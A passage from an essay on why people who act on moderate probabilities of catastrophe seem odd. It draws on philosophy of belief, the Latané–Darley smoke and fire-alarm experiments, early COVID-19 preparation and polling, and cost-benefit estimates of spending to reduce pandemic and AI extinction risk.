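Buchak does not discuss catastrophes, but her argument may help explain how warnings of them sound. A figure like Ord's one in six rests on general arguments and comparisons, not on anything like an eyewitness report. A listener could accept the number without feeling inclined to believe that the catastrophe will happen, and the same might be true at 80 per cent. That wouldn't be a reason to ignore the number. In another of Buchak's examples, someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara, whom you barely know, are in the room, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You shouldn't believe that Jake took it, but you should bet on him if you have to bet.

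The advocate believes outright that there is roughly a ten per cent chance of catastrophe, so a listener looking for a belief behind her behaviour can find one. Buchak treats it as a belief about how the evidence bears on the world, and it can be wrong, for instance if the evidence strongly indicates that nothing will happen.

His habit of reasoning from outright beliefs is still sensible. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) imagine Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD and must choose between two trains. Fares might have changed, the train might be late, and someone might mug him on the way. If he considered everything that might happen, the shop would close before he decided. People therefore take many uncertain things for granted by default, and Ross and Schroeder think that believing something is at least partly a matter of taking it for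 granted in this way.

People can drop the default when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose Sarah's housemate has told her that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. But when her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, visits, she gives him the tuna sandwich from the middle, because she can't tell the other two apart by looking. She has the same evidence both times. As Wimmer (2021) describes the account, a person in the dangerous case relies on her credence instead of her belief.

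Philosophers still dispute the details. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* describes a challenge from Alexander Dinges, who argues that a high credence disposes people to take a claim for granted just as a belief does. The advocate doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view it makes sense to take the world's survival for granted when booking a holiday, but not when deciding whether to guard against its end.

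Reasoning from outright beliefs can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the woman who has a biopsy for a lump that is probably harmless would seem odd too, and so would anyone who fastens a seat belt or insures a house against fire. Ross and Schroeder's account suggests one difference, since a person drops the default only when the consequences of a mistake are salient. Sarah can hardly overlook an allergic boy who is waiting for his lunch, but human extinction is much easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen it. Custom also makes wearing a seat belt seem normal, as a doctor's advice does for having a biopsy.

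### Beliefs that people don't expect to act on

A listener may also assume that the advocate never meant her probability to affect what she does. The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and spontaneous inference, and people use them without noticing, as when they walk round a table. People hold reflective beliefs for some further reason, such as an argument or the word of a teacher or priest. They may only half understand these beliefs, which may have little effect on their other beliefs or their behaviour.

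Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, uses this distinction in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) to argue that people are less gullible than their professed beliefs suggest. In 2016, many Americans accepted a rumour that prominent Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. One of them, Edgar Maddison Welch, went to the restaurant with a rifle to rescue the children and found none. Mercier points out that other believers left the restaurant one-star reviews online, which people don't do when they think they know where children are being held captive. He takes this as a sign that most of them held the belief reflectively.

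Welch's behaviour fitted the belief much better than leaving a bad review did, yet he still seems by far the strangest of the believers. This is partly because he was wrong and armed. But he also treated as ordinary fact what the others only professed, and an advocate who acts on her probability of catastrophe may surprise her listener in the same way.

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues for a related view of religion, that many religious people hold an attitude closer to imagination than to ordinary factual belief. He calls it "religious credence", though he doesn't mean a degree of confidence. A factual belief guides behaviour in every setting and gives way to contrary evidence, whereas a religious credence guides behaviour mainly in settings that call for it, such as worship, and survives a good deal of contrary evidence. Other philosophers dispute the contrast, and it certainly doesn't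 fit every believer. In the autumn of 1844, for example, some of William Miller's followers left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return before they would need them.

Some probabilities of catastrophe may also be reflective. In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those who replied, 48 per cent put the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Few of them behaved as if they thought so. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Some observers also suspect that the numbers mean less than they appear to. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments may never think of extinction as something that could happen, but can still write down a number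 when asked for one in a survey.

The survey answers hint that respondents' credences were not settled. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 5 per cent. When asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI systems, they gave a median answer of 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to come about, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and luck may account for some of the gap. Still, people with settled credences would probably have given more consistent answers.

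Some philosophers would say that a number like this isn't a credence. Buchak notes that one tradition defines a person's credence in a claim by what she would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true. A bet on extinction is worthless because nobody could collect the winnings, but a credence can still be tied to other choices. If a researcher would make all the same choices at 10 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, it is hard to say what makes 10 per cent her credence. Staying in her job doesn't by itself show that the number makes no difference to her choices, since she may think that resigning would change nothing.

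A listener can therefore reasonably doubt that an advocate believes the probability she states if she does nothing about it. He has less reason to doubt her sincerity once she has acted on it.

### Everyone else is sitting still

Seat belts don't seem odd when everyone wears them. Usually few other people take the precautions an advocate takes, and her listener may reason that if there were something to worry about, others would be taking precautions too.

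Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested how much other people's inaction affects a person's response to a possible emergency. While male students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the researchers let smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two other students who also didn't know about the experiment, and others sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. The researchers ended the session after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

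Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only one of the ten students with the passive actors did. In the groups of three ordinary students, somebody reported it 38 per cent of the time. If three people each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting it and paid no attention to one another, at least one would do so 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³).

The students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They also tended to say that the others had not influenced them. Latané and Darley proposed that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

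Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, ran a similar experiment with a fire alarm and no smoke. They told 150 people they were in a study of visual attention. Ten minutes into a dull picture-matching task, an alarm went off. Some participants were alone, while others stood next to an actor who either walked out or looked at the alarm and carried on. Half the participants were in a virtual copy of the laboratory, where a computer-generated figure replaced the actor. The table gives the results of both experiments. The separate counts for the real and virtual rooms are calculated from the paper's reported odds ratios and totals.

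| Setting | Alone | With people who ignored it | With someone who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, Latané and Darley | 75% reported it | 10% reported it | Not tested |
| Alarm in the real room, Kinateder and Warren | 17 of 25 left | 3 of 25 left | 23 of 25 left |
| Alarm in the virtual room, Kinateder and Warren | 9 of 25 left | 6 of 25 left | 15 of 25 left |

A passive companion had a very large effect in the real room and a much weaker one in the virtual room, where most participants assumed the alarm was part of the experiment. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving a building socially acceptable, and that nothing will ever do the same for the dangers of AI. The result in the real room suggests that even a fire alarm may not be enough, at least when the only other person present ignores it.

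If people treat a companion's inaction as evidence, they should think the danger is smaller when the companion stays. Kinateder and Warren asked participants afterwards how much risk they had felt they were in, and the answers did not differ reliably between those who had been alone, with someone who left, or with someone who stayed. The answers also did not help predict who had left. So some people may have stayed because they didn't want to make a fuss, whatever they thought about the danger. This is weak evidence, since the experiment was small and the differences were fairly close to statistical significance. It also conflicts with what Latané and Darley's students said about themselves, though people's explanations of why they stayed in a smoke-filled room are not always reliable.

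Other people don't always have this effect. The podcast Skeptoid discusses an analysis of video recordings of real street conflicts. Someone intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were around. A street fight is usually easy to recognise, whereas smoke from a vent could be several things. Most warnings of catastrophe are ambiguous like the smoke.

How much other people's calm should reassure you depends on whether they have judged the danger for themselves. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the smoke comes from a fire. Suppose also that someone who has judged for himself would stay seated 25 per cent of the time if there were a fire and 90 per cent of the time if there weren't. Seeing one such person seated should lower your estimate to about 22 per cent, and seeing two who judged independently should lower it to about 7 per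 cent. But if the second is sitting there only because the first is, your estimate should stay at 22 per cent. If both are waiting to see what you do, it should still be 50 per cent.

Even a 7 per cent chance is more than enough reason to walk down the corridor and ask about the smoke. That takes a minute, and would be worth doing for a much smaller chance of burning to death. The students could have been right to think a fire less likely because nobody else had moved, and still have been wrong to sit there. The same applies to a listener who is reassured because nobody else is preparing for a catastrophe, as many people could have been in the early weeks of COVID-19.

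Both experiments show how strongly other people's behaviour affects a person's own, which makes it plausible that someone who moves first looks odd. But neither measured what the people who stayed thought of anyone who got up, so the results don't show that the first person to move looks odder than someone who stays seated and says there may be a fire.

### Who bears the cost

A probability can be just an interesting topic of conversation until somebody asks for something because of it. Fermi could accept Szilard's ten per cent without giving anything up, but acting on it would have meant giving up a publication.

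Even if the advocate asks for nothing, her behaviour can imply criticism of her listener. Suppose they agree that the chance of catastrophe is ten per cent, and she takes a precaution that she thinks is worthwhile at any chance above one per cent. If she is right about that threshold and he has as much to lose, he should be taking the precaution too. He might not notice this while they only discuss the probability. People can resent those whose good behaviour makes them feel criticised, and a listener who feels this way has a motive to dismiss her as a crank.

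An essay in The Point, an American magazine, describes a phone call its writer made in early 2023 to a friend who had given up a medical degree to work on pandemic prevention and AI. The friend put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within ten years at roughly ten per cent, and was considering not saving for retirement. The writer already knew the argument from books by Ord and others, but had found it easy to treat them as intellectual exercises. Hearing it from a friend who might act on it produced a "sudden somatic realization" that the probability was about a world they might both have to live in. In Sperber's terms, a reflective belief had started to become more like an intuitive one.

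The writer had plenty of excuses for dismissing the claim. The essay complains about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, the fraud-tainted money that Sam Bankman-Fried had put into research on AI risk, and a racist email that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in the 1990s. The writer still raised their own estimate, because the friend knew far more about AI companies, had often been right when the writer was wrong, and had struggled with the question for years. The retirement plan made the number vivid, but it wasn't among the writer's reasons for raising the estimate.

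This counts against the idea that acting on a probability always makes an advocate seem less credible. It doesn't refute the explanation based on loss, because the friend was asking for nothing and any loss would fall mainly on him. The writer also had a reason to listen that most strangers lack. The conversation still raised a practical question for the writer, who, having accepted a higher chance of disaster, asks what a single person should do about it, cannot find an answer, and goes for a run.

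When an advocate wants something from other people, they can reasonably ask her for more justification than if she were only making plans for herself. Buchak's rule about expected value is meant for decisions in which the stakes are mainly the agent's own. She argues that blame requires belief, so if you think Jake probably stole your phone but don't believe it outright, you may bet that he did but shouldn't accuse him. An advocate who accuses an AI company of endangering everyone is blaming it, but she may not need to believe that the catastrophe will happen, since people blame drunk drivers who get home safely. She does need good grounds for believing that the company is taking the risk, and her listeners can ask for them.

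He can also refuse to pay for her precautions because he cares less about the outcome or thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. None of that is evidence about the probability, and he would be wrong to lower his estimate because the precaution was expensive. He would be just as wrong to call her inconsistent for guarding against something she doesn't expect, unless he would say the same to the woman with the lump. He has a better argument if he points to other people's calm and some of them have looked into the danger for themselves. Otherwise he would do better to be as frank as Barrett, who refused to lend Szilard the graphite but never claimed to know anything about neutrons.

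## Were people who prepared early for COVID-19 out of step with everyone else?

The early weeks of COVID-19 are a good test of how unusual it is to act on a probability, because we now know how the epidemic turned out and pollsters were already asking the public about it in January 2020. China reported the first cases, in Wuhan, on 31 December 2019. Morning Consult's *Even as CDC Says Risk of Coronavirus Is Low in U.S.* (2020) reports that about four weeks later, more than a hundred people had died, the virus had reached over a dozen other countries, and China was restricting travel for almost 60 million people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed five American cases and considered the immediate risk to Americans low.

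### Barnett's estimates

On 26 January Matthew Barnett, who wrote on online forums about reasoning and effective altruism, posted a warning about the outbreak. He thought it had a more than 2 per cent chance of killing over 50 million people within a year. People seemed to pass the virus on before they had symptoms, hardly anyone was immune, and there was no treatment. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each case infected 2.6 others. About 3 per cent of people with confirmed infections had died. Barnett could find no other recent outbreak with all these features.

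He later said the post had been very hard to write. He had always thought it important not to be alarmist, and had kept quiet for a while because almost nobody on the forums he respected was predicting anything big. Two friends persuaded him that this silence had little to do with the evidence. One reader of the post offered to bet up to $100, at even odds, that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000 by the end of the year. Someone accepted, and within about a week the reader thought he would probably lose.

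In late February Barnett raised his estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent. He then did a lot more research and cut it to about 5 per cent.

The disaster Barnett described did not happen. The World Health Organization later estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 together, which is less than a third of his figure over twice the time. This doesn't refute an estimate of 5 per cent, or even 20 per cent, but the higher one looks hasty. It relied on reports that 2 or 3 per cent of patients were dying, which left out many people with mild infections. Readers had raised this problem under his first post, and he himself gave it as the main reason the disaster might not happen.

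Acting on the estimate was still right, at least for the precautions Barnett recommended. He wanted people to learn how to avoid infection and to warn those most at risk, particularly the old. These precautions would also help in a far smaller epidemic, which was far more likely. A month later, Jacob Falkovich put the cost of a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100 on his blog Putanumonit. If these supplies were useful only in the disaster Barnett described, a household that gave it a 2 per cent chance should have bought them only if they would prevent at least $5,000 worth of harm in that disaster ($100 ÷ 0.02). That figure is much lower if milder epidemics are counted, and the food could be eaten even if no epidemic came.

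Stockpiling food turned out to matter less than Falkovich expected. One of his readers later asked whether the warning had been justified, since supply chains were holding up. Another reader, in Australia, thanked him, having taken a child out of school before the schools closed and told the grandparents that the family would stay away for a while. Those steps probably protected them better than stockpiling food would.

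Barnett thought that people like him would lose whatever happened. The experts who had stayed calm would say there had been nothing to worry about if the virus turned out to be mild, and that nobody could have seen it coming if it turned out to be terrible. Most people would believe them even then, he thought, because someone who predicts doom every year is bound to be right occasionally. A commenter asked how much money he had made by betting against the stock market. Barnett replied that his warning could be sound whether or not he had profited from it, and that another member of the forum had placed such a bet. The commenter made a better point in saying that predicting a disaster is easier than knowing what to do about it.

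Barnett was too pessimistic about his reputation. By April, well-known writers were praising the people who had worried early, and some were giving them more credit than they deserved.

### No handshakes

Falkovich published his essay, "Seeing the Smoke", on 27 February. The title refers to the experiment in which students sat in a smoky room because nobody else moved. He argues that people would rather get sick than look weird, and that most were waiting for permission to prepare, which he was now giving them. He had made modest preparations himself, stocking up for a month, putting off booking flights for April, and selling 10 per cent of his shares shortly before the market fell. A reader replied that some basic preparation was obviously right, and that it was also "extremely likely you will look foolish in six months for doing so".

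Falkovich accuses Vox of mocking people in Silicon Valley for worrying. He is referring to a 13 February article on Recode, Vox's technology site, that described a notice on the door of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice quotes the notice: "Due to the Coronavirus, No Handshakes Please. Thank you." Falkovich says the article contained several factual mistakes but doesn't list them. Stanford Global Health (2020), one of whose doctors Recode had interviewed, summarizes the article in mild terms, saying that local officials said the virus was contained for now and the technology industry was worrying anyway.

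Vice's writer was harsher, remarking that these business leaders had little or no medical expertise and that the CDC's guidelines didn't tell anyone to avoid contact with people who had no symptoms. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2020), the firm received "some heckling" over the notice. By 5 March, when the commentary appeared, several American cities had declared a state of emergency, and its writer thought it might be worth considering what technology companies had seen in their data.

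The firm seems to have been heckled just for going further than official advice. The hecklers can't have objected to the expense, because giving up handshakes costs almost nothing.

A commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog recalled supporting, at a faculty lunch in mid-February, the cancellation of a large physics conference in March. Several people laughed, and the head of department accused the commenter of "fear-mongering" in front of everyone.

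In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, Aaronson describes his own mistake. When a friend emailed on 4 February to ask what he made of the virus, he answered two minutes later that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now. By mid-to-late February, friends had convinced him that millions of people might die, and he said so publicly, but he took a few more weeks to behave as if he believed it. By the time he wrote the post, at the end of March, both parents of the friend who had emailed him had the disease. He thinks his problem was probably emotional and not intellectual.

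### A failure to act

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that hardly anyone could have predicted in mid-February how large the epidemic would become. The stock market reached a record high on 12 February. On 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3 per cent chance that there would be 200,000 cases a month later, a number that was reached. He thinks officials and journalists responded badly to a moderate chance of disaster, because they waited for proof and told people not to panic in the meantime. A journalist who thought there was a ten per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people could have put that in the headline.

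Alexander had seen people respond differently to similar probabilities before, in surveys he ran for a forum about reasoning. Many of the forum's regular users had signed up for cryonics, which means having their brains frozen after death in case someone can one day revive them. Those who had signed up put the chance that it would work at 12 per cent, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 per cent. Alexander says both figures may be far too high, but greater optimism doesn't explain why the first group signed up.

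Alexander's best example from 2020 is the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 6 February she wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play", and advised readers to buy food and other essentials. If that was a prediction, it was wrong, but her advice was right. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also urged people to prepare in February. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count that against her, because her point was that the epidemic might be terrible. This is fair, but the same defence would work for someone who warned about everything. To judge her habit of giving warnings, you would also need to know how much harm her false alarms did, and he doesn't try to work that out.

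He had suspected officials of lying about masks to save them for hospitals, but found that the CDC had been advising the public against masks for about ten years, including during earlier outbreaks. He thinks this is because doctors distrust any treatment that hasn't passed several good randomised trials, and often describe "not proven to work" as "doesn't work". They have good reasons for this, since plausible treatments have killed people. But he thinks that if a piece of cloth had an 80 per cent chance of helping to stop a pandemic, people should have worn one.

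Liptay, a forecaster, took the same view of governments. He told UnHerd that they should prepare for the "95% outcome", meaning one near the bad end of what might happen, in the hope of avoiding it. He thought officials should have acted even without seeing the pandemic coming.

Alexander separates prediction from action too neatly. He doesn't know what probability the officials had in mind, and 3 per cent is lower than the 10 or 20 per cent he thinks should have made them act (though the 3 per cent was the chance of a particular number of cases by a particular date). People's sense of what sounds reasonable can also change their predictions. Another of Aaronson's readers described trying to guess, on 9 March, how many Americans would die of the virus in 2020. The reader expected everyone to catch it and 1 per cent to die, which gives about 3 million deaths. That sounded crazy, so the reader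 wrote down 30,000. The true number was roughly 350,000, more than ten times the guess and about a ninth of the 3 million.

### How worried was the public?

Polls from the weeks when some people were preparing early for COVID-19 suggest that concern about the virus was widespread in the United States. Morning Consult's January poll found that about three in four American adults were at least as concerned about the new virus as they had been about Ebola in 2014. Rasmussen Reports' *Americans Are Confident U.S. Health System Can Handle Coronavirus* (2020) found that most expected the virus to spread to the United States, which it had already reached.

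In the fullest poll, by the health research organisation KFF, more than half of Americans were concerned about a widespread outbreak in the United States (Muñana, Hamel and colleagues, 2020, *The Public’s Awareness Of and Concerns About Coronavirus*). AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) reports less concern in the same month, with more people worried about catching flu than about catching the new virus. Medical Xpress' *Number of Americans concerned about coronavirus spikes, AP-NORC poll finds* (2020) compares that poll with one from March.

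| Poll taken in 2020 | Pollster | Finding among US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 26 January | Rasmussen Reports | 72% thought the virus likely to spread to the US |
| 24–26 January | Morning Consult | 47% thought someone in their state was likely to catch it |
| 13–18 February | KFF | 55% were concerned about a widespread US outbreak |
| 13–18 February | KFF | 43% were concerned that they or their family would get sick |
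| 13–18 February | KFF | 19% had changed travel plans, or bought or worn a mask |
| 13–18 February | KFF | 69% thought the government was doing enough |
| February | AP-NORC | 45% were worried about infection in their family |
| March | AP-NORC | Two in three were worried about infection in their family |

The polls conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people who expected an outbreak in their country did not always fear for their own families. The share of people worried about the economy also rose, from 55 per cent in early February to 69 per cent by 26 February, according to Morning Consult's *Concern Over Coronavirus’ Economic Impact Continues to Climb*.

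Far fewer people had taken precautions than were concerned. In KFF's poll, 65 per cent of those aged 65 and over were concerned about a widespread outbreak, compared with 40 per cent of those under 30. Yet only 18 per cent of the older group and 19 per cent of the younger had taken either of the precautions KFF asked about. Older people may have had fewer trips to cancel, and the question left out buying food and washing hands, so the true share who had acted was probably higher. Still, concern seems to have had little to do with who acted, and nearly one in five adults is too large a share to call odd.

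The same poll suggests why preparing could feel so odd in a Silicon Valley office or a physics department. Americans with a college degree had heard more about the virus than those with a high school education or less, but they were less likely to be concerned about a widespread outbreak (49 per cent against 61) or for their families (34 against 53). So an educated person who prepared in mid-February may have been more out of step with her colleagues than with the country as a whole.

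### Who was early?

Falkovich presented COVID-19 as a test that "rationalists", the community around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, were passing. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of that community, reviewed its posts and concluded that its claim to have been early is a myth. Shops in New York and elsewhere had sold out of masks in January, before the first relevant post that Bouchard could find on LessWrong. On 2 February the *New York Times* reported that many leading experts thought a pandemic likely. People posting on LessWrong didn't become really worried until the last days of February. By then the CDC had warned Americans that daily life might be severely disrupted, and San Francisco had declared a state of emergency, both on 25 February. On 26 February Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medicine. Falkovich's essay came out on 27 February, and shoppers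 were emptying a Costco in Oregon by the 29th.

One of Falkovich's readers later checked his complaints about the media against the *New York Times* and reached a similar view. The paper ran about 85 articles mentioning the virus in the first week of February. The reader thought only two mattered much for predicting a pandemic: the report of 2 February and another about whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Most of the rest reported cases, deaths and cancelled events, or said nobody knew how bad things would get. An opinion piece the following week advised people to trust the experts and not try to think harder. But by the week of Falkovich's essay, the paper was openly discussing a pandemic and how families could protect themselves, so he was roughly in step with it. The reader gave him more credit for selling shares ten days earlier, and for urging people to prepare when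 newspapers were only explaining how to do it.

Defenders of the community accuse Bouchard of using evidence selectively. Barnett's January post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, so a search of LessWrong misses it. A search of posts also misses private preparations, and Falkovich says several rationalists were preparing in earnest by the beginning of February. Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the British prime minister, has credited the community with persuading him that Britain had to change its policy. Bouchard replies that this shows only what Cummings happened to be reading. More than 200 British scientists had publicly called for tougher measures by 14 March, before the government told people to avoid unnecessary contact.

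Bouchard also cites a January poll by Morning Consult, in which 37 per cent of Americans said they were "very concerned" about the virus spreading in their country, and asks whether rationalists were any more worried. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Bouchard says people also gave surprisingly high answers about Ebola and Zika, though not as high. Telling a pollster that you are very concerned also takes no effort, and few of these people had yet changed their plans.

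Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background and a member of the effective altruism movement, gave perhaps the fairest verdict in April 2020. He thought many of the movement's members had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts. But he also thought that much of what they later said about the virus was ignorant and overconfident, and that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of them. Aaronson had advised people to listen to contrarians who don't mind being sneered at, but one of his readers asked how many other contrarians had been wrong about the virus. Another reader had begun preparing in January after reading reports by experts.

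People who prepared early were therefore not much more worried than the general public, at least judging by what each group said. Most people thought the government was doing enough, and Morning Consult found that they trusted the CDC far more than the president or Congress. Some officials also acted early. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, declared a local one on 10 February, three days before Recode's article about handshakes. Official advice on what ordinary people should do came later, and the CDC's advice on masks was poor. But until the last week of February, the widest gap was between what people said they feared and what they did about it, so anyone who acted early could look strange even to colleagues who shared the fear.

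Falkovich credits rationality with teaching him to act before others did. One of his readers doubted this, since the reasoning needed only school mathematics and a little research. The reader thought the rationalist community had instead given its members a few other people who were also preparing, so that preparing no longer felt weird.

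## What does ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommend when the chance is one in ten or one in a hundred?

The woman with the lump and the household that bought dry food in February 2020 could have used the same rule. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL plus the certain cost C. The precaution is worth taking when C is less than rpL, or in other words when

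p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The biopsy would prevent the whole loss, so r was 1 and the threshold was one in a hundred. If biopsies missed half of all cancers, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would be one in fifty.

Whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten or one in a hundred changes the recommendation only for precautions whose threshold, the probability at which expected benefits equal costs, lies between the two. A cheap, effective precaution is worth taking at either probability, while an expensive one that barely works may not be worth taking even at one in ten. People who argue about which probability is right often overlook this and assume that the answer settles what to do.

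### Putting a price on the loss

Governments that use this rule need to express L in money. For deaths, US agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum they will pay per death avoided when they reduce many people's risks slightly. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year, often by about 1 in 10,000, or by looking at how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would pay an average of $1,000 each for that reduction, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

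About 340 million people live in the United States. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss of all of them comes to $3.4 quadrillion. Cutting a 1 per cent chance of that loss by a tenth lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth a thousandth of the total, or $3.4 trillion. A $10 billion programme would cover its cost if it lowered the chance by about three in a million. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth funding at any probability above about 1 in 34,000, including one in ten and one in a hundred. This calculation leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

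The $3.4 quadrillion figure is suspicious because it is nearly 120 years of American national income. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, and people wouldn't necessarily pay in proportion to avoid large ones. Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. At that rate she would have to pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and she doesn't have that much. Even avoiding a 1 in 100 chance would take $100,000, more than average annual output per person. As she paid more, she would have to give up things that mattered more to her, so she would offer less for each further reduction in risk.

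How much this matters depends on the size of the precaution. The $10 billion programme costs each American about $29, which is well within the range of choices people actually make. At the standard rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would cost $10,000 each. People could pay that over a decade, but the reduction is ten times as large as those economists usually ask about. For a reduction of several points, the same rate gives sums that most people could not pay.

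### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans now alive. They start with Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if spread evenly.

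They then put together a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks sewage for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the risk.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year. That leaves $646 billion, about 80 per cent of which would go to Americans alive today. On assumptions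 they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, and their most cautious calculation leaves little room for error. If the programme worked half as well as they assume, its benefits in that calculation would be $323 billion and it would fail the test. With the main value of a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, it would pass even if it prevented a catastrophe in only one world in 4,000.

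Much of the programme doesn't depend on strange probabilities. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize is for pandemics, and they note that COVID-19 alone would justify spending it. By one estimate, that pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the yearly cost of the pandemic measures. Pandemics of that size have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent about one in five. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in their estimates but at most $10 billion of the cost. On their cautious assumptions, that spending would be justified if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 15 in a million.

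### Jones's larger sums

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. He starts from COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's national income in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

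In Jones's model, people choose how much to spend on safety during a decade, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The model assumes that money matters more to people when they have less of it. In the baseline case, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety every year for ten years.

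| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% |
| A year's income removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as another present population | 29.5% |

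Because nobody knows how well the spending would work, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk from 2 to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent, but about one simulation in eight still gave zero.

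These figures look too high even by Jones's own valuation of life. In the March 2025 version of the paper, he values removing the removable half of the risk at 60 per cent of one year's income. In the baseline case, people remove two thirds of that half, which should be worth about 40 per cent of a year's income. But spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs them more than a year and a half's income. The model seems to include only one year of the ten-year cost. If it included all ten, the baseline recommendation would be to spend nothing, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

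The baseline assumes that money does very little to reduce the risk, so this result doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Jones assumes that spending a full year of American income, about $29 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to do nearly thirty times as much per dollar. If spending on AI safety worked that well, a rough recalculation suggests spending a little over 1 per cent of national income a year. This is close to Jones's more modest claim that at least 1 per cent is justified in most cases. Nobody has good evidence about which assumption is nearer the truth.

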